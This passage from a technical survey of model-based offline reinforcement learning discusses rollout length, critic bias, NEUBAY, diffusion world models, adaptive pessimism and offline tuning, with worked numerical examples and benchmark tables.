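Here r̂_j is the predicted reward j steps into the rollout, and V(ŝ_H) is the critic's value at the state where the rollout ends. The target multiplies this value, and any error in it, by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.95 at 5 steps, 0.53 at 64, 0.08 at 256 and 0.006 at 512. If the critic values the last state at 600 instead of 400, a 5-step target is 190 too high and a 512-step target is only about 1 too high.

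The drawback is that the rewards come from a model whose errors tend to grow along the rollout. Extending the rollout by one step replaces V(ŝ_H) with r̂_H + γV(ŝ_(H+1)). If the critic is too high by b at both states and the new reward is too high by e, the error in the target changes by

γ^H [e − (1 − γ) b]

The extra step therefore helps as long as the reward error is below 1 per cent of the critic's error. When b is 200, the model's reward can be wrong by up to 2 per step, which is half the robot's reward. When b is 20, the limit is 0.2, so long rollouts are most useful when the critic's error is large.

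The table shows the error in the target for b = 200 and two kinds of reward error, a constant 0.1 and one that grows by 0.01 with every step.

| Steps H | Weight on the critic | Error, constant reward error | Error, growing reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 190.7 | 190.3 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 109.9 | 118.4 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 24.5 | 87.2 |
| 512 | 0.006 | 11.1 | 96.6 |

With the growing error, the best horizon is about 200 steps. The relevant reward error is the gap between the predicted reward and the reward the policy would really earn at that point. This gap may stay small even if a rollout drifts far from the real path, for example if it gets the phase of the robot's stride wrong but the speed right.

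A critic can get the same effect from ordinary one-step targets if it trains on every transition of a long rollout. If the critic fits each one-step target to within δ and its error at the last state is ε, its error at the first state is at most

δ (1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) + γ^H ε

As H grows, the second term vanishes but the first can approach 100δ. The bound compares the critic with the policy's true value in the learned model, so the model's own errors are additional.

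### Rollouts that continue until the models disagree

NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian") relies on long rollouts instead of a penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues introduced it in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (released in December 2025, presented at ICML in 2026). NEUBAY treats the networks in its ensemble as equally likely versions of the real environment and maximises the average return over them, whereas PhyB gives most weight to the versions in which the policy does badly.

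A choice between two slot machines illustrates the reasoning. The recordings cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for the second machine, so an agent with a strong enough penalty always plays the first. Without a penalty, the agent tries the second machine for a while and then stays with the better one. The agent loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains much more if that machine is better. This strategy requires memory, so NEUBAY's actor and critic are recurrent networks that take the whole episode so far as input.

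Long rollouts need a model whose predictions do not grow uncontrollably. NEUBAY uses 100 networks, each representing one possible environment, so it keeps the same network for an entire rollout. It also applies layer normalisation, which rescales a network's k internal features at every step so that their vector has length √k. The predicted state can then move by at most √k‖W‖ per step, where W is the matrix of output weights, so its distance from the starting state grows at most linearly with the number of steps.

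This bound limits the size of the errors but does not make the predictions accurate. Ni and colleagues replayed recorded actions in models trained on six datasets and compared the results with three kinds of recordings for each. The worst errors exploded in 16 of the 18 combinations without layer normalisation and in none with it.

NEUBAY sets the horizon of each rollout by how much the networks disagree. At each step, it measures the standard deviation of the networks' average predictions and stops the rollout when this exceeds a threshold, which is a quantile of the same quantity on the recorded data. At a quantile of 1.0, the rollout continues until the networks disagree more than they do on any recorded transition. At 0.9, it stops when they disagree more than they do on 90 per cent of recorded transitions. Small changes in the quantile can have large effects on the horizon. If every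 generated step had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, rollouts would last ten steps on average, and with a chance of 0.1 per cent they would last 1,000.

When NEUBAY stops a rollout because the model is too uncertain, it still uses the critic's value at the last state. MOReL instead sends the agent to a final state with a large negative reward, so its targets never include a critic estimate at an uncertain state. This let MOReL use rollouts of up to 500 steps in 2020.

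On 17 of the 21 D4RL and NeoRL locomotion datasets, a quarter of NEUBAY's rollouts lasted about 128 steps or more. Discounting reduces the critic's weight to 0.28 at 128 steps, but most rollouts are shorter, so discounting alone probably does not explain the method's success. Longer rollouts also leave fewer edge-of-reach states, and the experiments do not separate this effect from that of discounting.

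### What happens when rollouts are shorter

The sweeps over rollout length are the strongest evidence for the method. The table gives average normalised scores on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, with all other settings unchanged.

| How a rollout ends | Average score |
|---|---|
| Disagreement above quantile 1.0 | 80.1 |
| Disagreement above quantile 0.999 | 69.6 |
| Disagreement above quantile 0.99 | 45.1 |
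| Disagreement above quantile 0.9 | 22.5 |
| After 256 steps | 70.6 |
| After 10 steps | 24.8 |
| After 3 steps | 14.8 |

The low scores came with inflated Q-values, and the results with fixed horizons help to explain why. A stricter quantile changes which transitions the rollouts contain as well as how long they are. A ten-step limit doesn't select transitions by uncertainty, yet it fails almost as badly, so the failing runs have short rollouts in common. The 256-step limit falls furthest behind the adaptive rule on Walker2d medium, where it scores 60.2 and the adaptive rule scores 106.4.

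HalfCheetah is the exception, as it was in the simulator test by Sims and colleagues. On its medium-expert dataset, NEUBAY scored 109.4 with the loosest threshold and 109.6 with the strictest.

NEUBAY has no explicit penalty, but it has other protection against overestimation. It trains ten critics and uses the lower value of two picked at random in each target. Replacing this rule with standard SAC lowered the average score to 70.3, and to 23.6 if rollouts also stopped at the 0.9 quantile. MOPO and similar methods often give recorded data a weight of 0.05 in the loss, but the best weight for NEUBAY was 0.5 or 0.8 on 11 of the 12 datasets. Ni and colleagues describe a large weight as a softer form of regularisation. Smaller ensembles also reduced the score, to 71.6 with 20 networks and 65.9 with five.

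The weight on recorded data and one learning rate were chosen for each dataset from 15 combinations by testing the final policies in the simulator. Most competing methods are tuned the same way, so the comparison is fair, but this tuning isn't possible when only recorded data is available.

### Adding a penalty to long rollouts

Ni and colleagues tested whether long rollouts make penalties unnecessary by subtracting λ times the networks' disagreement from each generated reward. They divided the disagreement by its average on the recorded data, so a transition with average disagreement has its reward reduced by λ.

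| λ | Average of 12 datasets | Hopper medium | Walker2d medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 106.4 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 96.6 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 105.8 | 77.9 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 74.0 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 64.8 | 81.9 |

The drop to 57.4 at a λ of 5 is unsurprising, because that penalty subtracts more per step than the 4.6 that the reference expert earns on Walker2d. The flat average between 0 and 0.2 is misleading because large gains and losses cancel out. A penalty of 0.2 greatly raises the score on Hopper medium but cuts it by more than a quarter on Walker2d medium.

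Choosing the best λ for each dataset after the fact would give an average of 86.8, above the 83.6 of VIPO, the best earlier method in the comparison. The 86.8 is too favourable because it uses the highest of five noisy results for each dataset. But the gain on Hopper medium is too large to be noise, which suggests that long rollouts reduce the need for a penalty but don't remove it everywhere.

Results from ADM-V2, which generates full episodes and keeps a penalty, support the same conclusion. According to Ni and colleagues, its long horizons help most with a strong penalty and can reduce performance with a weak one. Unlike NEUBAY, which stops its rollouts where the model is unreliable, ADM-V2 continues them and relies on the penalty to limit the damage.

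### Mazes and narrow datasets

NEUBAY matches the leading methods on D4RL locomotion but does worse elsewhere. The table compares its average with that of the best earlier model-based method on each benchmark. Adroit is a set of D4RL tasks in which a simulated hand manipulates objects.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best earlier model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
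| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY's performance depends on the data. Ni and colleagues rank it among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with mediocre behaviour and moderate variety, on 5 of 11 with poor behaviour, and on only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and little variety. With narrow data, the networks have little to learn from outside a small region. For safety-critical uses, the recommended remedy is to restore the penalty.

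In AntMaze, NEUBAY scores 66.1 and 74.4 on the two datasets from the smallest maze, below 20 in the medium mazes and close to zero in the large ones. Short rollouts are not the main problem, because the strictest threshold lowers the average across the four datasets with non-zero scores only from 43.2 to 32.7. On one of the small-maze datasets, it raises the score from 66.1 to 86.0. Even the smallest penalty cuts the four-dataset average to 5.0.

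The sparse reward probably limits how much long rollouts can help, because even a long generated trajectory contains no information about which direction is better if it never reaches the goal. Ni and colleagues blame limited exploration and the difficulty of modelling contacts with walls.

Memory matters much more in the mazes than in locomotion. Without it, the AntMaze average falls to 1.3, while the D4RL locomotion average falls only to 75.8 and the NeoRL average rises slightly, to 66.8. The slot-machine argument for adapting during an episode therefore explains little of NEUBAY's success in locomotion.

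### Predicting several steps at once

NEUBAY still feeds each prediction back into the model. Predicting a whole sequence at once is another way to limit the growth of errors. *Diffusion World Model* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible sample remains. Given a recorded state, the action taken there and a desired return, the model generates the next several states and rewards together. The critic is trained on the multi-step target above.

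The diffusion versions still scored well at horizons up to 31 steps, while versions with an ordinary one-step model usually scored best at one or two steps. Across nine D4RL datasets and three learning algorithms, the diffusion versions averaged 64.3 and the one-step versions 44.6.

The discount on the critic's value explains little of this gain, because the critic's weight is still 0.93 at 7 steps, the longest horizon in the main results, and 0.73 at 31 steps. Better predictions are a likelier cause, but the methods also differ in where their actions come from. In the one-step versions, the current policy chooses every action in the rollout. The diffusion model generates no actions, so its sequences follow the recorded behaviour, which keeps them near the data.

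A closer test replaced the diffusion model with a transformer, a sequence model that still predicts one step after another. The average score fell from 67.9 to 44.2 with TD3+BC as the learning algorithm, and from 64.1 to 51.9 with IQL. This supports the case for predicting all the steps together. However, the diffusion model brought little or no improvement over using no model, since plain TD3+BC scored 69.3 and plain IQL 60.1.

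Ding and colleagues describe their target as a form of value regularisation, because the generated futures resemble the recorded ones. To avoid excessive pessimism, they also ask the model for returns higher than those in the data, which counteracts the regularisation. The resulting target estimates the value of a better policy if high returns in the recordings came from better actions, but it is too high if they came from luck. Luck matters less for the D4RL robots, which move deterministically, than it would in a hospital.

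This method trains its critic only on recorded state-action pairs, so the critic's value for the final generated state is reliable only if that state resembles a recorded one. Asking the model for unusually high returns makes that resemblance less certain.

*DAWM* (2025) generates long trajectories with a diffusion model, then infers the actions between successive states so that the critic can train on one-step transitions. The critic is therefore updated at every generated state except the last in each trajectory. DAWM avoids multi-step targets, citing an earlier analysis in which longer targets brought diminishing returns even with perfectly accurate dynamics. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a critic with small errors gains little from extra steps.

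A third design, used in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), samples a state that the policy might reach n steps later, for a given n, without generating the states in between. It generalises an older type of model that samples a state at a random distance, with nearer states more likely. At γ = 0.99, about 8 per cent of those random distances exceed 256 steps, and predictions that far ahead are hard to learn. The new method caps n during value learning to keep training stable.

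### Trajectories as extra training data

Some recent methods generate trajectories once, add them to the dataset and run an existing offline algorithm on the result. Most of their safeguards apply to the data, before any critic is trained on it.

Qing, Chen and colleagues (2025) train two diffusion models in *BiTrajDiff*. Starting from a recorded state, one generates the states that might follow, and the other the states that might have come before. Joining the two halves at the recorded state gives a path between states that no recorded trajectory connects. Two more networks fill in the actions and rewards.

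The backward half of a BiTrajDiff trajectory ends in a recorded state, so it has the same advantage as the predecessor models of Jafferjee and colleagues, but the forward half ends in a generated state, where BiTrajDiff does not correct the critic's value.

Instead, it filters the trajectories twice. The first filter scores how unusual each generated state is compared with the recordings and keeps the trajectories with the lowest totals. It examines states one at a time, so a trajectory can pass even if it contains an impossible movement between two ordinary states. The second filter keeps the trajectories with the highest predicted total reward, which favours trajectories whose reward is overestimated. Suppose all trajectories would earn the same total reward and the errors in their predicted totals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The tenth with the highest predicted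 totals would then be overestimated by about 17.5 on average.

Adding the filtered data raised IQL's average score over nine D4RL datasets from 77.5 to 85.5, and TD3+BC's from 75.1 to 83.5. Three other diffusion-based methods of adding data scored between 83.8 and 84.7 with IQL, so generating in both directions has only a small advantage there. The advantage is larger with TD3+BC, where the best of the three scored 80.2. Both algorithms already limit the policy's use of unfamiliar actions, which may be why errors in the generated data did little harm.

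*Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also filters by dynamics and then by predicted return, but for a problem closer to TAVT's, in which much of the data comes from an environment whose dynamics differ from the target's. The first filter keeps the trajectories that best fit the target dynamics, which a filter based only on familiar states would not check. A reward model trained on data from both environments labels the generated transitions, so the second filter tends to keep trajectories whose rewards this model overestimates.

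Wang, Wu and Nan (2026), in *Trajectory Generation with Conservative Value Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, return to an ordinary dynamics model and control the policy that acts in it. They first train an offline policy with an added term, guided by value estimates, that makes it choose conservative actions. This policy then generates the trajectories, which should stay close to the recordings because its actions do. The method improved existing offline algorithms and took much less time than diffusion models to train and generate data. It applies conservatism to the actions that produce the data, so the algorithm trained on that data has to handle any remaining overestimates at generated states.

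## When a smaller bias gives a better return

Papers that propose penalties, mixed next states or longer rollouts usually credit their better policies to a smaller bias. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to claiming that less bias always means a higher return. That claim may be too strong, but some results support it. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that Double DQN, which picks an action with the current critic and takes its value from the older copy, overestimated far less than DQN and scored much higher on several Atari games. In TAVT, the mixing coefficient with the smaller bias also gave the higher return, and NEUBAY's worst scores came with inflated Q-values.

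In all these cases bias and return changed together, which does not show how much return depends on bias. A policy chooses between actions by comparing their Q-values, so a small bias that changes their ranking can do more harm than a large one that does not.

### A bias that changes no choice

Suppose the walking robot can take a short step, worth 301, or a lunge, worth 291.1. If the critic overestimates every Q-value by 50, it rates them at 351 and 341.1, and the robot still takes the short step. The same holds for any constant c, because Q(s, a*) > Q(s, a) implies Q(s, a*) + c > Q(s, a) + c. The constant doesn't change an actor network's updates either, because they follow the slope of Q with respect to the action, which stays the same. The bias can differ between states, say 50 in one and 5 in another, as long as all the actions in a state share it.

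This rule applies to a critic that has finished training, and further training can break it. Suppose the robot stands next to a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping onto the goal has a value of 1, and waiting one step first has a value of 0.99. Adding 0.05 to both values doesn't change which action the robot prefers. But the next Bellman update resets the value of stepping onto the goal to 1, because nothing follows the end of an episode, and sets the value of waiting to 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, so the robot waits. If the updates are otherwise exact, the error fades and the robot steps onto the goal again after the fifth update. If each update adds a new error, the robot may wait for ever.

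*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another exception, for agents that combine several objectives by a non-linear formula. Suppose an agent rates speed and energy saving separately and maximises their product. An action rated 3 and 3 scores 9, and one rated 1 and 8 scores 8, so the agent prefers the first. Adding 2 to all four ratings changes the scores to 25 and 30, so the agent prefers the second. The D4RL tasks have a single reward, so this exception does not arise there.

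### One wrong value that reverses a choice

Now suppose the critic is exact everywhere except at the virtual state where the lunge ends. That state is worth 290, but the critic estimates 305. The target for the lunge becomes 4 + 0.99 × 305 = 305.95, which exceeds 301, so the robot lunges and loses 9.9 of return. If the critic is exact at 9,999 other states, its average bias is 0.0015, far below the average bias of 50 that did no harm in the earlier case.

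A short derivation shows which quantity matters. Let e(a) be the critic's error for action a, and suppose the policy prefers a to the best action a*. Then the critic must rate a at least as high as a*, and so

true value of a* − true value of a ≤ e(a) − e(a*)

Choosing the wrong action loses at most the difference between the two actions' Q-value errors, so any bias they share cancels. In the example, the errors are 14.85 for the lunge and 0 for the short step, which limits the loss to 14.85. The actual loss is 9.9.

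*ADDQ* (2025) also distinguishes global shifts from local differences, and it proposes a correction that varies locally. The bias is rarely uniform because noise inflates some values more than others. Q-learning can prefer a branch with a negative average reward to one with a positive average if the negative branch is much noisier.

An underestimate can also reverse a choice. If the critic undervalued the state after the short step by 15, it would rate that step at 286.15, and the robot would again lunge. But overestimates can cause a wrong choice in many more cases. Suppose the robot has 100 actions and the best is worth 9.9 more than each of the others. Overestimating any of the other 99 by 15 makes the robot choose wrongly, while underestimating an action by 15 does so only if it is the best one.

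The policy also learns to reach overrated states and avoid undervalued ones, which is why Sims and colleagues could repair a collapsing policy by correcting values at a tiny fraction of states. So the damage comes from bias that differs between actions, especially upward bias where the policy can reach it, neither of which the average bias measures.

### Gains from a less pessimistic critic

If differences in bias do the harm, lowering Q-values can be as damaging as raising them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that CQL lowers them too much. On all the D4RL locomotion datasets they plot, CQL's average Q-values stay well below the best returns in the data. Their method, ILQ, tries to estimate a fair value for unrecorded actions and then limit it.

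For a recorded action, ILQ uses the ordinary Bellman target. For an unrecorded one, a dynamics model predicts the reward and next state, which give an imagined value. ILQ also samples several actions from a model of the recorded behaviour and takes the highest Q-value among them as a ceiling. The target is

min(imagined value, ceiling) + δ

where δ is a small adjustment. Take δ = 0 and a ceiling of 301. An unrecorded action with an imagined value of 200 keeps it, and one with an imagined value of 340 gets 301. CQL would push both down without asking where they lead.

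The table gives normalised scores averaged over the three robots. MCQ is a 2022 method that pulls the values of unrecorded actions towards the same kind of ceiling but has no dynamics model.

| Dataset | CQL | MCQ | ILQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.2 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
| Medium | 58.3 | 77.9 | 83.1 |
| Medium-replay | 72.6 | 83.2 | 85.9 |
| Medium-expert | 101.9 | 104.3 | 109.5 |

Summed over the twelve datasets, CQL scores 729.0, MCQ 873.6 and ILQ 920.4. The gains over CQL are largest where the recorded behaviour is poor, because a policy can benefit most from unrecorded actions there. MCQ achieves about three quarters of ILQ's gain, so most of ILQ's gain seems to come from milder pessimism rather than from the model's predictions.

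The evidence that CQL is biased is weaker than the evidence that ILQ scores higher. If CQL's policy does worse than the best episode in the dataset, an accurate critic should also output values below that episode's return. Some of the gap between CQL's values and the best return may therefore be correct, and comparing those values with the returns of CQL's own policy would show how much.

The experiments with the ceiling show that too little pessimism can make a policy fail. Without the ceiling, the score on HalfCheetah medium rose, but some policies on Hopper medium collapsed completely. Liu, Wu and colleagues also varied δ between −2 and 2 on four datasets. Negative values lowered performance slightly but never caused a failure, whereas positive values sometimes made the policy fail on Hopper medium-expert.

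An adjustment of 2 is small beside Q-values in the hundreds, but it applies only to unrecorded actions, so it changes how the actions rank. Suppose the imagined value always exceeds the ceiling. With δ = 2, the policy takes the unrecorded action in every state, and the extra 2 enters every target. The bias follows b ← γ(b + 2) and approaches 198 at γ = 0.99. With δ = −2, the policy takes the best recorded action, whose target has nothing subtracted, so no error accumulates.

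### A better policy with slightly more bias

Zhang, Sun and Xiong (2026), in *GoldenStart*, report a case where the better of two policies has the larger bias. Their test environment has six crescent-shaped regions of reward, and the recordings leave out the two best. A teacher network is trained to imitate the recorded actions. A student network is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, but is penalised for departing from the teacher. GoldenStart gives both networks a better starting point by learning which of the teacher's possible actions have the highest Q-values according to the critic. The baseline uses the same teacher and student without this step.

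The weight on imitation controls how far the student may deviate from what it imitates. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias at four weights but reported a return only for the last.

| Method and imitation weight | Bias | Return |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenStart, 0 | 10.0 | none given |
| GoldenStart, 1 | 7.0 | none given |
| GoldenStart, 10 | 1.1 | none given |
| GoldenStart, 100 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| Baseline, 100 | 0.3 | 7.0 |

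Because the returns are missing, the table does not show whether the policy improved as the bias fell from 10.0 to 0.4. The baseline's results at other weights give partial evidence. At a weight of 1, its return fell sharply, and the policy aimed at points between the tips of the crescents, which the critic overrated and which give no reward. At a weight of 0, the return was zero. In both cases, large bias and failure occurred together, as expected if a smaller bias gives a better return.

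The last two rows are at most a mild counterexample, because their biases differ by 0.1 and each is about 4.3 per cent of the return. The comparison does show that the remaining bias explains none of the gain in return. Both policies stay close to recorded behaviour, and the better one chooses better actions within that range.

ILQ and GoldenStart both concern unrecorded actions in recorded states. ILQ uses a predicted next state to value such an action, but it never starts a transition from a predicted state. Neither experiment measures the bias at generated states, so they support the general argument about ranking but do not show how large a bias a model-based critic can tolerate.

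### One strength for every state

Most penalties use a single coefficient for the whole dataset, and raising it does not always make the critic more accurate. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Q-values with Monte Carlo returns on two Walker2d datasets. The absolute error was large without correction, shrank as the correction grew stronger, and rose again at the strongest settings, probably because the critic had begun to underestimate the returns.

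Even the best single penalty is a compromise between states. Suppose that in one state, which the recordings cover well, an unrecorded action is 10 better than the recorded one and the critic estimates this correctly. The policy takes that action only if the penalty is below 10. In another state, with few recordings, the unrecorded action is 20 worse, but the critic overrates it by 40, so it looks 20 better. Avoiding it takes a penalty above 20. No single penalty works in both states, but 5 in the first and 25 in the second would.

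Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, train a small network that outputs a coefficient β(s) for each state. The rule compares the recorded action with the range of actions that the policy would take. If the policy is a normal distribution and the recorded action lies z standard deviations from its mean, the loss for β(s) is proportional to

(n² − z²) β(s)

where n sets the width of a trusted range. With n = 2, a recorded action at z = 1 gives a positive factor of 3, so training lowers β(s) and trusts the critic more. At z = 3 the factor is −5, and training raises β(s), which pulls the policy back towards the data. The width n starts small and grows during training, so the method is strict at first and relaxes once the policy has settled near the recordings.

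Luo and colleagues also apply the regularisation selectively, so that it does not tie the policy to bad recorded actions. Depending on the dataset, they apply it only to episodes with high returns or to actions that a separately trained critic rates above the state's average. They added both changes to CQL and to TD3+BC, which penalises the policy for deviating from recorded actions. The table gives average scores over twelve locomotion datasets and six AntMaze datasets, from four training runs each.

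| Algorithm and tasks | Original | With adaptive, selective regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, locomotion | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| CQL, locomotion | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| TD3+BC, AntMaze | 22.0 | 46.0 |
| CQL, AntMaze | 49.0 | 67.8 |

The gains are large on mediocre data, such as Hopper medium, where TD3+BC's score rose from 58.7 to 101.6. TD3+BC hardly changed on the expert datasets, as expected when staying near the data is already the right policy. The adaptive coefficient accounts for only part of the gains, because the new versions also include the selection step and a normalisation layer that guards the critic against extreme overestimates. In a separate comparison, the adaptive version still did better than one with a fixed coefficient. The method has its own settings, including the first and last values of n and the threshold for a high return.

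Other methods vary the pessimism by action. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOSER, which uses a dynamics model to predict where an unrecorded action leads. If the predicted state is unfamiliar, or worth less than the state that the best familiar action reaches, training pulls the action's value towards the lowest possible return. Otherwise the action receives a bonus equal to the difference in value between the two predicted states. If the lunge leads to a familiar state worth 320 and the best familiar action leads to one worth 300, the bonus is 20. The penalised values are deliberately far too low, which does no harm if the actions are bad. The bonus is riskier because it rewards actions that lead to predicted states with high values, including any that are high by mistake.

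Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, train the ranking directly. Their loss trains the critic to rate a successful recorded action above a slightly altered copy, the slightly altered copy above a heavily altered one, and that above a random action. Actions from failed episodes need only rank above random ones. This matters when most recordings are failures, as in two of their robot-arm tasks, where the starting policy succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Averaged over three such tasks in simulation, RankQ succeeded 38.2 percentage points more often than the next best method. But this order is a guess, since an altered action can be better than the original. The agents could also keep learning by interaction, which corrects some wrong guesses.

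### Choosing the strength without the environment

The bias is a poor guide for tuning because measuring it requires returns from the real environment. Researchers usually test the finished policies there, as with NEUBAY. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) object that leading offline methods depend on these tests for tuning and often do not document them, even though the field's purpose is to avoid interaction with the environment.

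Training several policies with different penalty strengths and keeping the one whose critic predicts the highest return tends to favour penalties that are too weak, because a weaker penalty usually leaves more upward bias. A constant bias is harmless within one critic, but it can change the ranking when critics are compared. Suppose a weak penalty gives a policy worth 300 and a critic that is uniformly 60 too high, while a stronger penalty gives a policy worth 330 and a critic that is 10 too high. The predicted returns are 360 and 340, so the worse policy is selected.

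Critic values can still reveal failed policies. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains agents to decide how long buses should wait at stops, using records from a period without such control. Across many settings, the policies split clearly into two groups, those with high returns and those that had learned nothing useful, and the critic's value was enough to tell them apart. Fine-tuning a penalty is harder because it requires ranking policies that all work.

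*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) prefers the critic whose starting values are closest to the recorded returns, which average −1.36. CQL came closest. This test catches extreme overestimation, but it has the same flaw as the comparison with the best returns in the data. It favours imitation, because a correct critic for a policy that improves on the recordings would fail it.

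A comparison of candidate policies is fairer when it evaluates them all with the same method, because any error they share cancels. One such method is fitted Q evaluation, which trains a new critic on the recorded data to estimate a finished policy's value. Fellows and colleagues report that it overestimated considerably in several domains in earlier tests, and that it has its own settings, which people tune online. Their alternative, TOReL, runs every candidate in the same ensemble of dynamics models.

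TOReL first chooses the ensemble's settings by minimising the posterior information loss. For networks that predict a normal distribution, this loss is the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction plus the variance between its members, both scaled by the noise in the outcomes. The two parts should be about equal, because an error much larger than the variance means that the networks make similar wrong predictions. TOReL then trains a policy with each candidate strength, runs it in the sampled models and keeps the one with the highest median return. This only requires the predicted return to rise with the true return, so a bias shared by all the policies does not affect the choice.

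The theory behind the first step limits how far the policy can fall short of the best one. With I for the information loss of the worst-case policy and R for the largest possible return difference, the shortfall is at most

2R √(1 − exp(−I / (1 − γ)))

For rewards between 0 and 4 and γ = 0.99, R is 400. When I is 0.001, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 247. When I is above about 0.003, the bound exceeds 400 and rules nothing out. I is estimated from recorded transitions, but the bound requires its value under the policy that makes it largest. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing models than for guaranteeing a return.

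The experimental results are better than the bound suggests. SOReL, a companion method that also learns its policy inside the ensemble, predicted real returns with less than a quarter of the average absolute error of fitted Q evaluation. TOReL matched or beat selection by fitted Q evaluation, and did about as well as a tuning method that searches using real interaction. However, the SOReL tests used datasets designed to cover many behaviours. On narrow data the ensemble becomes unreliable, and its error may differ between candidates. A policy trained with a weak penalty may get a high median return by exploiting the ensemble's mistakes. Fellows and colleagues accept that estimates are biased when data are thin, and use the spread between the models as a warning.

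*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) also compares hyperparameter settings inside a model learned from logged data, but for agents that keep learning in the real environment. Those agents can recover from a poor choice, so their success is weak evidence about penalties on a policy that must work as soon as it is deployed.

TAVT's mixing coefficient should be easier to choose than most offline penalties, because its agent can interact with the training tasks. Researchers could withhold a few training robots, treat their body masses as unseen tasks and keep the coefficient that gives the highest return on them. But the withheld robots would be more like the remaining ones than the test robots are, and the recorded next state is a better substitute when the robots are similar. A coefficient chosen this way would probably be too low for masses in the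 middle of the gap, unless the decoder's errors grow there as fast as the errors from using the recorded state.
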